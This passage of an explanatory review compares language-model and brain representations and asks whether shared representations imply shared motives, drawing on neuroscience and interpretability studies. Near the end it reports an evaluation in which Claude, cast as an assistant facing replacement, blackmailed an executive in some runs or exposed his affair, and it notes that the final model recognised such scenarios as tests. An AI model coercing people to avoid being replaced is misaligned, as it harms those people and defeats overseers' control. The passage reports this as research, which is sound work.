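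The contrast between regions is less informative, though, because the classifier and RSA are different tests. A classifier has to separate only two groups, while RSA compares the whole arrangement of 36 definitions. For RSA, the researchers represented each definition by joining the activations for up to 21 tokens in order. Two representations could therefore differ partly because the words came in different positions, which may be one reason the match centred on auditory cortex. A larger model, or a better summary of each sentence, might match more of the brain.

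Even the ventromedial prefrontal cortex result doesn't settle whether the activity reflects a personal stake. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the desirable traits 84 on average and the undesirable ones 15. Because their tastes so closely matched what people generally like, the experiment can't separate a participant's own liking for kind people from the knowledge that most people like them. Separating the two would require participants who disagree about which traits are desirable, or traits that help one participant and harm another.

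### Inferring the goals of moving shapes

Viewers of a social scene often have to work out what someone else wants. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in 25 people who watched 50 ten-second animations of two creatures moving around a simple space. The creatures could push objects, and they helped, hindered or ignored each other. Participants had to pay attention to whether each pair was friendly, neutral or adversarial.

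The researchers compared two models of how people make this judgment, neither of them a language model. SocialGNN is a neural network that receives visual information, such as the creatures' positions, speeds, sizes and physical contacts and the positions of the walls, and it learned to classify relationships from this information alone. SIMPLE works by inverse planning. It proposes goals for the creatures and a relationship between them, simulates how they would then move, and checks the simulation against the video. Roughly, it applies Bayes' rule:

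P(relationship | movement) ∝ P(movement | relationship) × P(relationship)

For example, suppose one creature pushes an object towards the place where the other is trying to take it. Suppose also that a friendly creature would do this 60 per cent of the time, a neutral one 20 per cent and an adversarial one 5 per cent. If all three relationships were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the pair is friendly after the push is 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71.

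SocialGNN and SIMPLE both matched activity in the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, which responds to interactions between people, and the right temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about others' beliefs. Each model also explained something that the other didn't. Malik's team had expected SocialGNN to match the first region and SIMPLE the second. In an exploratory analysis, SocialGNN's match peaked in the early and middle parts of a video, while SIMPLE's grew towards the end. This change was significant in the superior temporal sulcus and just short of significance in the temporoparietal junction.

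A network with no explicit information about goals or beliefs therefore explained activity in a region known for representing them. So even if a language model's activations matched activity in the temporoparietal junction, the model wouldn't necessarily be working out what anyone wants. Malik and colleagues mention newer systems that use language models to infer goals, but say researchers have developed these mainly in settings simpler than the videos in their own study.

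SIMPLE shows the gap between represented value and value that drives choice even more clearly, because it represents each creature's goal but pursues neither. Adding the probabilities of the creatures' physical goals to its features didn't significantly change its match with the brain. RSA would also give a model the same score if it swapped the labels "friendly" and "adversarial" for every pair. The viewers had no stake in which creature got its way either. The researchers had planned to examine the medial prefrontal cortex, which partly overlaps with the valuation circuitry, but its activity patterns were too unreliable to analyse.

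### Sorting emotional videos

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* that a multimodal model, which processes video as well as text, matched the brain's arrangement of emotions better than people's own reports did. They used 2,180 short clips chosen to provoke emotions and existing brain scans of five people who had watched them all.

1. They showed Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model with 7 billion weights, about 7.1 million sets of three clips. Each time, it had to say which clip evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. A language model, Llama 3.1, did the same task for 5.5 million sets using written descriptions of the clips.
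2. An algorithm gave each clip a list of 30 numbers that accounted for these answers as well as possible.
3. They compared the lists with the brain scans, using both RSA and an encoding model.

In the second step, the probability that clips i and j belong together and clip k is the odd one out is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ is the list for clip i and the dot stands for the inner product. If two clips of kittens have an inner product of 2, and each has an inner product of 0 with a clip of a car crash, the crash is the odd one out with probability e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79.

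The multimodal model's lists matched brain activity better than the language model's lists or lists based on human ratings. Du and colleagues highlight this advantage in the temporoparietal junction, the inferior parietal lobule, parts of visual and temporal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. They also examined areas linked to reward, such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, but do not highlight an advantage there.

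For the "human self-reports" in this comparison, between 9 and 17 people recruited online had rated each clip on 34 emotions or 14 more general qualities, such as arousal. Du and colleagues then computed which of three clips had the most different ratings and treated the answer as a human judgment. They acknowledge that no person did the odd-one-out task. So the model did better than a summary of other people's ratings, and the study didn't compare it with how the five viewers said they felt.

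Du and colleagues prompted the model to assume it was an expert "with the ability to feel specific emotions for each video", so its descriptions of its own responses were part of a role. They attribute the model's ability to its knowledge of how people express emotion, not to experience.

For RSA, the researchers kept the clips whose brain responses an encoding model predicted best. They give the number of clips as 100 in one sentence and 1,000 in another, and they don't specify which features the encoding model used. If it used features from the multimodal model, the selection favoured that model. The selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the encoding analysis used all the clips and also tended to favour the multimodal model.

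The odd-one-out task can't reveal whether a viewer has a stake in what the pictures show, however good the match. Someone who loves horror films and can't stand kittens would still pick the car crash as the odd one out. Two viewers with opposite tastes could give the same 7.1 million answers, and the algorithm would then produce the same lists for both. The answers don't record the sign of a preference, whereas in the earlier examples of reversed preferences the sign was lost when researchers calculated the similarity score.

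### Vision networks that predict feelings

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested how much emotion a network needs to match human emotion. They used 180 vision networks with no emotional machinery, including 72 trained only to recognise objects in photographs. People had rated 900 pictures for arousal, valence and beauty, and another 562 for beauty alone.

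For each layer of each network, the researchers fitted a regularised linear regression to predict a picture's average rating from the layer's activations. They tested each prediction on a picture left out of the fitting. To allow for disagreement between raters, they divided the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings by the squared reliability of the ratings. For valence, the average correlation was 0.663 and the reliability was 0.992, so the networks explained about 0.663²/0.992², or 45 per cent, of the variance any model could explain.

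| Rating | Average correlation with people's ratings | Share of explainable variance | People whose ratings were less typical than the networks' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.69 | 51% | 78% |
| Valence | 0.66 | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty, first set | 0.75 | 57% | 74% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.67 | 61% | 100% |

Across the four rows, the average was 53.5 per cent, and the best purely visual network reached 72.9 per cent. No network with random weights did better than its trained version. The deepest layers, which carry the most information about what is in a picture, gave the best predictions.

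Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception may contribute more to people's feelings than many psychological theories suggest. A simpler lesson is that a system can predict feelings without having any. People largely agree about which pictures are pleasant, and what is in a picture explains much of that agreement. If a picture shows a kitten, the network's activations encode that, and a regression fitted to human ratings links kittens to pleasantness. If the regression weights were reversed, the same activations would predict the ratings of a population with the opposite tastes just as accurately.

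Valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant something is, is the rating closest to wanting, and the networks were weakest on it. Their predictions were closer to the group average than the ratings of only 17 per cent of people were. It is possible that feelings about good and bad depend on something that object recognition lacks. But people agreed with each other more about valence than about arousal, so the networks had to be more accurate to outperform the average person.

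### An alternative explanation of the emotion result

Conwell and colleagues' result suggests another explanation for Du's findings, which is that the multimodal model, Qwen2-VL, may have matched the brain better than the lists based on human ratings because its answers contained more visual information. If the objects in a picture predict much of what people feel, they may also predict much of the brain activity that emotional clips produce. The model processed the clips themselves, while the lists reduced each clip to 34 emotions or 14 qualities, which leave out most of what the clip showed.

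One of Du and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They tested how often each set of lists placed the emotion category that people had reported for a clip among the three closest categories. The language model succeeded for 72.4 per cent of clips and the multimodal model for 70.1 per cent. So the multimodal model was no better at recovering human emotion categories, although it matched the brain better. Its closer match also appeared in the medial superior temporal area, which processes visual motion. Du and colleagues interpret the closer match as evidence that a system needs sensory experience to represent emotion as the brain does. It could equally mean that parts of the brain that respond to emotional clips also represent what the clips look like.

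Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing an ordinary vision network with the brain in the same way and measuring what Qwen2-VL adds. Du and colleagues tested how closely the odd-one-out answers of several such networks, including ResNet and CLIP, matched those derived from human ratings, but their main brain comparison covers just the two models that answered the questions and the lists from ratings. Conwell and colleagues' findings are a reason to run this control, but they don't show how it would turn out, because the study used ratings of still pictures and recorded no brain activity.

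Du and colleagues also changed one number in a clip's list and had a video generator alter the clip to match. Lowering the "sexual desire" number turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress, and raising a "fear" number added a vehicle leaping through flames to a quiet campfire scene. These edits show that the numbers encode recognisable content, and Du and colleagues also take them as evidence that the numbers influence the features that cause emotions. But the edits changed the videos, not the model's own decisions. Tests of whether emotion concepts inside a language model alter its choices address motivation much more directly.

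### Scans of people making moral judgments

Of these subjects, morality seems the closest to shared goals. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model on moral judgments makes it more similar to the brain, and whether training it on brain activity makes it better at moral judgments. The researchers described their study as the first to measure this similarity for moral reasoning, and hoped that increasing the similarity would help with AI alignment.

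Karpov's team took its brain data from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues. Participants read short scenarios that described moral, immoral or neutral actions, including accidental and intentional harm, and rated how moral each action was on a scale from 1 to 4. The team used a version of the recordings that summarised brain activity in 1,024 regions.

The language models were BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, which have between 108 million and 864 million weights. Unlike GPT-2, these models learned mainly to fill in missing words. The researchers then trained them further on two tasks: labeling actions from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios, as acceptable or wrong, and predicting the activity of the 1,024 brain regions. They tried several combinations of this training, with 450 runs in total, and then calculated a brain score for three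 of the four models by averaging over layers.

| Further training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v2-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.173 | 0.271 |
| Moral judgments | – | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| Moral judgments and brain activity together | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.273 |
| Moral judgments, then brain activity | – | 0.144 | 0.264 |
| Brain activity, then moral judgments | – | – | 0.237 |

The only increase in the table, from 0.271 to 0.273, is negligible because each score had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Training on brain activity as well as moral judgments didn't improve moral judgments either. On the standard ETHICS test, RoBERTa-large averaged 79.0 per cent after training on moral judgments alone and 80.6 per cent after training on both. Its best runs reached 91.8 and 91.4 per cent respectively.

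Karpov and colleagues also looked separately at brain regions that earlier studies had linked to moral reasoning, thinking about others' minds, language and vision. They included vision as a control and expected no improvement there. The models did no better in the other regions than in the visual ones, and the researchers say that the experiment did not achieve the desired effect. Since the participants were reading, activity in many regions may have followed general features of the task, such as how much text they had read. Because the models matched visual cortex equally well, there is little reason to think that the scores depend on moral content.

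This is weak evidence that moral training can't change a brain score, because many of the training runs barely worked. DeBERTa's three runs on moral judgments alone averaged 64.1 per cent on the ETHICS test, where guessing gives about 50, although the best reached 92.3. The paper reports accuracy and brain scores separately, so it's unclear whether the DeBERTa model with a brain score of 0.266 had learned to make moral judgments. RoBERTa's results are a little more informative, because it seems to have learned the task in most runs, and its brain score was lower after every kind of training. Karpov and colleagues blame the small amount of brain data and call for larger moral datasets.

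A higher score would have been hard to interpret. The scanned participants judged what other people had done, and training on ETHICS taught the models to produce similar judgments. A second DeBERTa trained on the same scenarios with every label swapped would call theft acceptable and kindness wrong. Like the networks that learned opposite values, the two copies could still have identical hidden layers, and so the same brain score. A correct judgment also doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it, and some patients keep their moral knowledge after an injury or illness has changed their motives.

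### Moral concepts in larger models

The models in Karpov's study are small by current standards. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but used no brain data. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern and each layer, they averaged the model's activations for scenarios that involved that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of activations.

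They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral concerns. In all seven base models, posts about a concern lay further along its direction than posts about ordinary social norms. The separation was often modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 relative to the spread of the posts. Since a base model has learned only to predict text, the moral directions didn't come from anyone rewarding moral behaviour. Post-training made some directions more distinct and others less. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the separation for care grew by 0.35, while in the smallest Qwen model, separation shrank for all five concerns.

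Yu and colleagues cite work in which different moral concerns produced overlapping but distinguishable patterns of brain activity. They also cite a 2025 preprint by Karami, Zandi and Hatami that, according to its title, found that moral representations in language models align with human neural moral structure. Such a match would extend Karpov's question to larger models, but it would still concern how a system arranges moral concepts, which may not show what the system values. A person who despises authority and one who reveres it could both separate scenarios about authority from scenarios about fairness.

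Steering is more informative because it shows whether a direction raises or lowers a model's score for a concern. Yu's team added a concern's direction to a model's activations while it answered a standard moral values questionnaire, and subtracted it in other runs. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. Steering also shifted the models' answers on a general values questionnaire and a question about political ideology. So these directions influence what a model says it values, which no brain score can show.

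But a model gives up nothing by agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire. It could also answer as a person with the relevant values would, much as Yudkowsky's actress could play a miser, and steering might only change which person it plays. To find out whether steering a model along a direction for care makes it care, researchers would have to give it choices in which protecting someone means losing something it otherwise pursues.

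## Cases in which people and animals share representations but not motives

Even if a language model represents theft the way a brain does, it is hard to check whether the model also objects to theft. Motives are easier to check in people and animals, because what they eat, approach, pay for and avoid gives a fair idea of what they want. Researchers can therefore compare brains to test whether similar representations come with similar motives.

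### Monkeys and people looking at the same pictures

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed two macaques and four people the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. They recorded 674 single neurons in the macaques' inferior temporal cortex, measured the same area in people with fMRI, and compared the two species using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

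Across all pairs of pictures, the dissimilarities in the two species correlated at 0.49. In both, the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed separate groups within the animate ones. The match also held within the two main categories, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate things and 0.20 among inanimate ones. Kriegeskorte and colleagues hadn't expected such a close match, because the distinctions that matter for a macaque's behaviour may be very different from those that matter for a person's.

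Macaques and people differ in some of their motives. A macaque tends to treat a steady stare as a threat, for example, while a person may find it friendly. But they also want many of the same things, such as sweet food and company. The experiment is only a loose test of the inference, because it measured no preferences. The macaques just kept their gaze fixed, and the people watched for colour changes in a small cross.

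Faces were a partial exception to the match. The correlation was −0.05 among human faces alone and 0.12 among animal faces alone, although each figure is based on only 66 pairs. Human faces also produced more distinct patterns in people than in macaques. Monkey and ape faces showed the opposite trend, but it was not significant. If this pattern holds, each species represents its own members in more detail, so what matters to an animal may affect what its brain learns to tell apart. That still would not show whether the motive is friendly or hostile, because an animal needs to recognise both rivals and friends.

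### Rats that lack salt

A cleaner test compares the same animal before and after a change in what it wants. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how food is more rewarding to someone who is hungry, and warmth to someone who is cold. In the 1980s the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested that the body's state also changes the appeal of cues that predict a reward, such as the smell of a bakery.

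Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported an example in *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage just before each squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then gave them drugs that depleted their sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and gnawed it, although the salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

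The rats had no chance to learn anything new about the lever, so their knowledge of it presumably had not changed. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that the shift occurs in animals that have never been in the deprived state.

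One way to describe the change is to separate what the lever predicts from what the prediction is worth:

value of the lever = P(salt | lever) × u(salt, sodium level)

Suppose the lever's value is P × u, where P is the probability that the lever predicts salt and u is the worth of salt to the rat in its present state. If the lever always predicts salt, P stays at 1. When a rat with enough sodium becomes depleted, u changes from −1 to +1, and so does the lever's value. The simplest temporal-difference learner stores only the final value, so it would still avoid the lever. With a learning rate of 0.5, its stored value would rise from −1 to 0 after one taste of salt in the new state and to 0.5 after a second.

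Dopamine neurons also respond differently to salt when the body lacks sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats with normal sodium levels licked less when they tasted salt, and their dopamine neurons fired below the resting rate. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously, and their dopamine activity peaked higher than the researchers had seen for sugar. We could not predict from the learning rule and the taste alone whether a rat would seek the salt, because that also depends on how much sodium is in its body.

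Salt may be an extreme case. The same study describes it as the only food known to either punish or reinforce depending on the body's state, whereas hunger mostly makes good food better. Robinson and Berridge also found more activity in the ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex of salt-depleted rats, so a recording from the valuation circuitry could have detected the difference.

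### Representing a preference one doesn't share

A person's brain can also represent someone else's values alongside their own. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested which of the two appears in brain activity when a person watches someone else choose.

1. Participants ranked ten foods. They then learned the preferences of two other players, one with similar tastes to theirs and one with very different tastes. The players were computer programs, but the participants believed they were people.
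2. In the scanner, they watched each player choose between slot machines that dispensed three foods with different, hidden probabilities. They never saw which food came out.
3. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that they would receive a food from one of their choices at the end.

Copying a player's choices works when the player has similar tastes but is a bad strategy when their tastes differ. Doing the opposite is then better but doesn't always work. Suppose the player values three foods at 3, 2 and 1, while the participant values them at 0, 9 and 10. A machine that always dispenses the second food is worth 2 to the player, and so is a machine that dispenses the first and third equally often. These machines are worth 9 and 5 to the participant, who should strongly prefer the one that always dispenses the second food. To see this, the participant has to work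 out what each machine dispenses and then apply their own tastes.

The 43 participants included in the analysis mostly behaved as if they were inferring other players' hidden rewards from those players' choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which makes this kind of inference, explained their behaviour better than an imitation model did, even when the imitation model could reverse its values for the player with different tastes.

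The researchers then looked for brain areas whose activity tracked the value of the player's choice. If an area's activity reflected the participant's own tastes, it should rise when the similar player made a choice that was good for that player, and fall when the dissimilar player did. No area showed this pattern. Activity in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose in both cases, so it tracked the choice's value to the player, whether or not the participant would have wanted the food. This area is part of the network that people use to think about other minds.

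The experiment could detect the sign of a preference because it compared the same area in the same person across two players. But some of the activity might reflect expectation, because observers also expect players to make the choices they value. Collette and colleagues reduce this worry by showing that inverse reinforcement learning explained activity in the front part of the area better than an imitation model, which also predicts the player's choices.

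Participants whose dorsomedial activity more closely followed the dissimilar player's values made better choices for themselves (correlation 0.39). When they made their own choices after watching this player, activity in an area further forward followed how much they themselves valued each option. Participants therefore used values they represented but didn't share to get what they wanted.

### Knowledge that survives brain damage

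Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the valuation circuitry, are the best-known human examples of knowledge without the usual motives. One of them, E.V.R., was a comptroller with a wife and two children when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, he still performed normally on cognitive tests, but his conduct changed so much that he went bankrupt and his wife and friends left him.

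Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether the patient had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of ways to handle social situations, predict the consequences and reason about moral dilemmas, and his answers were normal. He still knew what a sensible person would do, but this knowledge no longer controlled what he did.

Other patients fit this description less well. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* found that 20 patients were worse than healthy people at reading emotion from nonverbal expressions. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that such patients think of fewer effective solutions to real-world problems, especially social ones. So for many patients, part of the explanation could be that they understand other people less well.

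Motivation can also remain when ability is lost. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, had 13 patients repeatedly choose between two decks of cards before seeing pictures of child refugees. With one deck, they had to focus on the child's feelings, and with the other, on the child's appearance. The researchers expected the patients to avoid the first deck, but the patients chose it 47 per cent of the time on average, compared with 44 per cent for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37 per cent for healthy people.

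The groups were small, but the 95 per cent interval puts the patients between roughly 8 points below and 28 points above the healthy people. A large loss of willingness is therefore unlikely, at least on this task, where empathy took only a few seconds of effort. Scheffer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants overheard a partner talking about a personal tragedy before they divided money. Healthy people gave more to partners who seemed to be suffering, but the patients did not. Patients may be willing to empathise with someone without being willing to give up more for them.

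Prefrontal damage early in life has a different effect. *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage* describes two patients with such damage who behaved badly, as people whose damage occurred in adulthood do, but who were also poor at social and moral reasoning. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues suggest that the damage had kept the two patients from learning social conventions and moral rules. An adult can keep moral knowledge after losing some of the motives behind it, but a child may need those motives to acquire the knowledge. A text-trained network gets its moral concepts without developing as a child does, so the human link between motives and moral knowledge may not apply to it.

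### Moral judgment in psychopathic offenders

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 people without convictions. Everyone answered 21 moral dilemmas. In some, saving several people required harming someone at a distance, for example by flipping a switch that diverts a trolley, and in others it required harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than direct harm, and answers did not differ significantly between groups.

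The title claims more than the evidence supports. The question after each dilemma was "Would you X?", which asks what someone would do rather than whether it is right. The researchers also gave a separate questionnaire on topics such as keeping promises and not stealing, and the groups again scored about the same. But the study did not measure caring about right and wrong. The closest measure was a stress test, in which the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other groups but not in the psychopathic group. The offenders' crimes are better evidence of their conduct, but the non-psychopathic offenders had committed similar crimes and also made ordinary judgments, so the gap between judgment and conduct isn't specific to psychopathy.

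The sample was also too small to rule out moderate differences. On 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which the harm benefited others, the psychopathic group accepted the harm more often than the controls did, and on four of these the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The reported psychopathy checklist scores also cast doubt on the diagnoses. The group's average was 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if everyone scored between the cut-off of 26 and the scale's maximum of 40.

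Later work is divided. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists four studies in which psychopathy did not affect decisions in moral dilemmas and three in which it made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. It concludes that psychopathic traits affect moral choices but not judgments. This agrees with the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong, but not with Cima and colleagues' finding that psychopaths answered "Would you X?" the same way as other people.

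Other studies find that judgments differ too. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and miss judgments about causing distress. It found that these judgments vary with psychopathic traits in the general public. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a survey that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Psychopathy probably changes moral knowledge slightly and conduct much more.

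The brains of psychopathic and other people may still work differently when they make these judgments. Cima and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which people with high psychopathy scores judged the same dilemmas as others did, but with less activity in the amygdala and more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Comparing brain activity might therefore have revealed a difference that the answers didn't. Scheffer and colleagues mention related work in which psychopathic offenders could empathize when researchers encouraged them to, but did not do so spontaneously.

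### Friends and political allies

Good evidence also links similar brain activity to similar attitudes. In *Similar neural responses predict friendship*, Parkinson, Kleinbaum and Wheatley (2018) mapped the friendships among students in a graduate programme and scanned 42 of them as they watched the same film clips. For each of the 861 pairs, they measured how closely activity rose and fell together in the same brain regions. Friends responded most alike, and the similarity declined with distance in the social network. The pattern remained after they controlled for traits such as age and gender.

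Friends often enjoy and pursue the same things, although friendship isn't itself a motive. We would therefore expect this result if similar responses reflected similar interests, but it could also come from shared habits of attention or shared experience. The students already knew one another, so the study can't show whether similar people became friends or friends grew more alike.

Leong, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied political attitudes, which are closer to goals, in *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content*. They scanned Americans with conservative or liberal views on immigration while the participants watched news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches on the subject. In dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, participants' responses were more similar to those of people who shared their views than to those of people with opposing views.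 The difference was larger when speakers talked about risk or used emotional and moral language. Participants whose brain activity closely resembled that of the average conservative or the average liberal were more likely to shift their views towards that group's position.

People want different outcomes on immigration, so this is the strongest evidence here that neural similarity can carry information about motives. Yet the difference appeared in the same general area that represented another player's tastes in Collette's experiment. The two political groups might have differed in how they interpreted a speaker's intentions, and not only in what they wanted. The correlation between the activity and later changes of opinion suggests that the activity had some connection with the participants' own views, but it can't show which caused the other.

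### Why the evidence is better between people

One reason is that these studies compared the same region in two people directly, without fitting weights. This kept the sign of the relationship, which an encoding model loses. If one person's activity rises whenever the other's falls, the correlation is negative. Researchers can make this comparison because people share an anatomy, which lets them match regions and assume that a rise in blood oxygen means much the same in both people. A language model has no parts that they can match to brain regions in this way.

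Even two people who show the same increase in activity in the brain's valuation circuitry may not share a motive, because that increase can accompany something a person has less reason to want. In *Dissociating Value Representation and Inhibition of Inappropriate Affective Response during Reversal Learning*, Zhang, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2016) taught 18 people that one coloured square predicted money and another didn't, and then switched the colours. Activity in one part of ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the size of the reward. A lower part responded more to the first colour after it stopped predicting money, which the researchers attribute to the brain suppressing a response it no longer needed.

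Whether similar representations are evidence of similar motives depends more on common causes than on the technique used to compare them. Macaques and people inherited a similar visual cortex from shared ancestors, along with a liking for sweet food and a dislike of pain. Two students in one class also share much of their culture and schooling, so a large part of the remaining difference in how they watch a film may come from what each finds interesting or upsetting. Similar responses can therefore be a clue to similar wants without causing them. In the same way, a Glasgow accent is good evidence that a person grew up in Glasgow, because people pick up accents where they live. The same inference fails for a speech synthesiser, which doesn't get its accent by growing up somewhere.

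A language model has no inherited drives, and no body that makes salt attractive on one day and disgusting on another. Models' brain scores vary with size, architecture and training data, which aren't what distinguishes friends from strangers. Calibrating a similarity score on pairs of people would therefore tell us little about what the score means for a person and a network.

A defender of the inference can point out that people and language models do have one common cause, human writing. A model might therefore acquire some of the writers' motives along with their concepts, but writers want conflicting things, as the blackmailer and his victim do. Collette's participants could represent a stranger's liking for a food without acquiring it, and we can't tell from the similarity between a model's representations and ours which of the wants it represents, if any, it has acquired.

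## Choices and value signals measured in language models

Researchers can study a language model's choices without brain data by offering it options and recording which ones it picks. They can also change its activations to see whether the picks change. Its choices show which of two options it favours, information that the similarity scores lose.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed work of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its choices. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "desperate". For each word, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average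 over all the emotions. They also removed the directions in which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text. They call the result an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams in an otherwise identical message. The main axis along which the vectors differ also correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might show it.

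To measure preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked the model which of two it would prefer. They asked about every pair in both orders, 4,032 questions in all, and compared the scores the model gave to the answers A and B. From the results they gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" got 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" got 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" got 583.

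They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of emotion vectors on the words describing it. The activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" and at −0.74 with that of "hostile". These correlations could come from the wording alone, since a model eager to defraud people could still represent fraud as hostile.

Steering is a better test. The researchers added an emotion vector wherever the model read one of 32 activities, left the other 32 alone, and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77 per cent of their comparisons with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the size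 of the shift closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

The emotion vectors make the model more or less likely to pick an option, depending on the emotion. But adding "blissful" may also change how the model interprets the option's description. It could interpret "format data into tables" as a more delightful task than usual and favour it for that reason, even if its preferences stayed the same.

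The preferences are also only stated. The model picked a letter and then did neither activity, so we can't tell whether it would give anything up for the activities it rated highly.

Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to measuring pursuit with a test that required the model to act. It played Alex, an AI assistant at a company, and learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. When the researchers subtracted a lot of "calm", the model often told the entire company about the affair instead.

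The test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised such scenarios as tests and never blackmailed anyone. The result is good evidence that emotion concepts affect a model's actions as well as its stated preferences. However, Kyle and the company were fictional, and a model that treats the scenario as fiction could be writing what a desperate character would do.

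### Whether the model has a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or about to write. If a text mentions a calm person and an angry one, the vector for each person's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that person. The researchers got very similar vectors from dialogues between a human and an assistant and from dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no sign of a separate set of vectors for the assistant's own emotions, though they can't rule one out.

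They also searched for a lasting state by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages with the strongest responses contained little emotion. The team suspects it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

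A sodium-depleted rat's need for salt persists from one cue to the next until it eats some. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude, although the model might reconstruct an emotion from earlier parts of a conversation when it is relevant. Even without such a state, the model can have lasting preferences, such as a stable ranking of activities, because its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

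### A signal for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a different signal in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. By "value" they mean the likelihood that the model's current approach will achieve its goal. They found the signal in three steps:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The only feedback is +1 or −1.
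2. At some point in each conversation, the player works out the rule. The researchers took the next paragraph, in which the player satisfies the rule at the first attempt, and measured Qwen's activations on it.
3. They averaged the activations on the words after the dash and subtracted the average on the words before it. At the dash, success goes from likely to certain, so the difference between the averages should reflect value.

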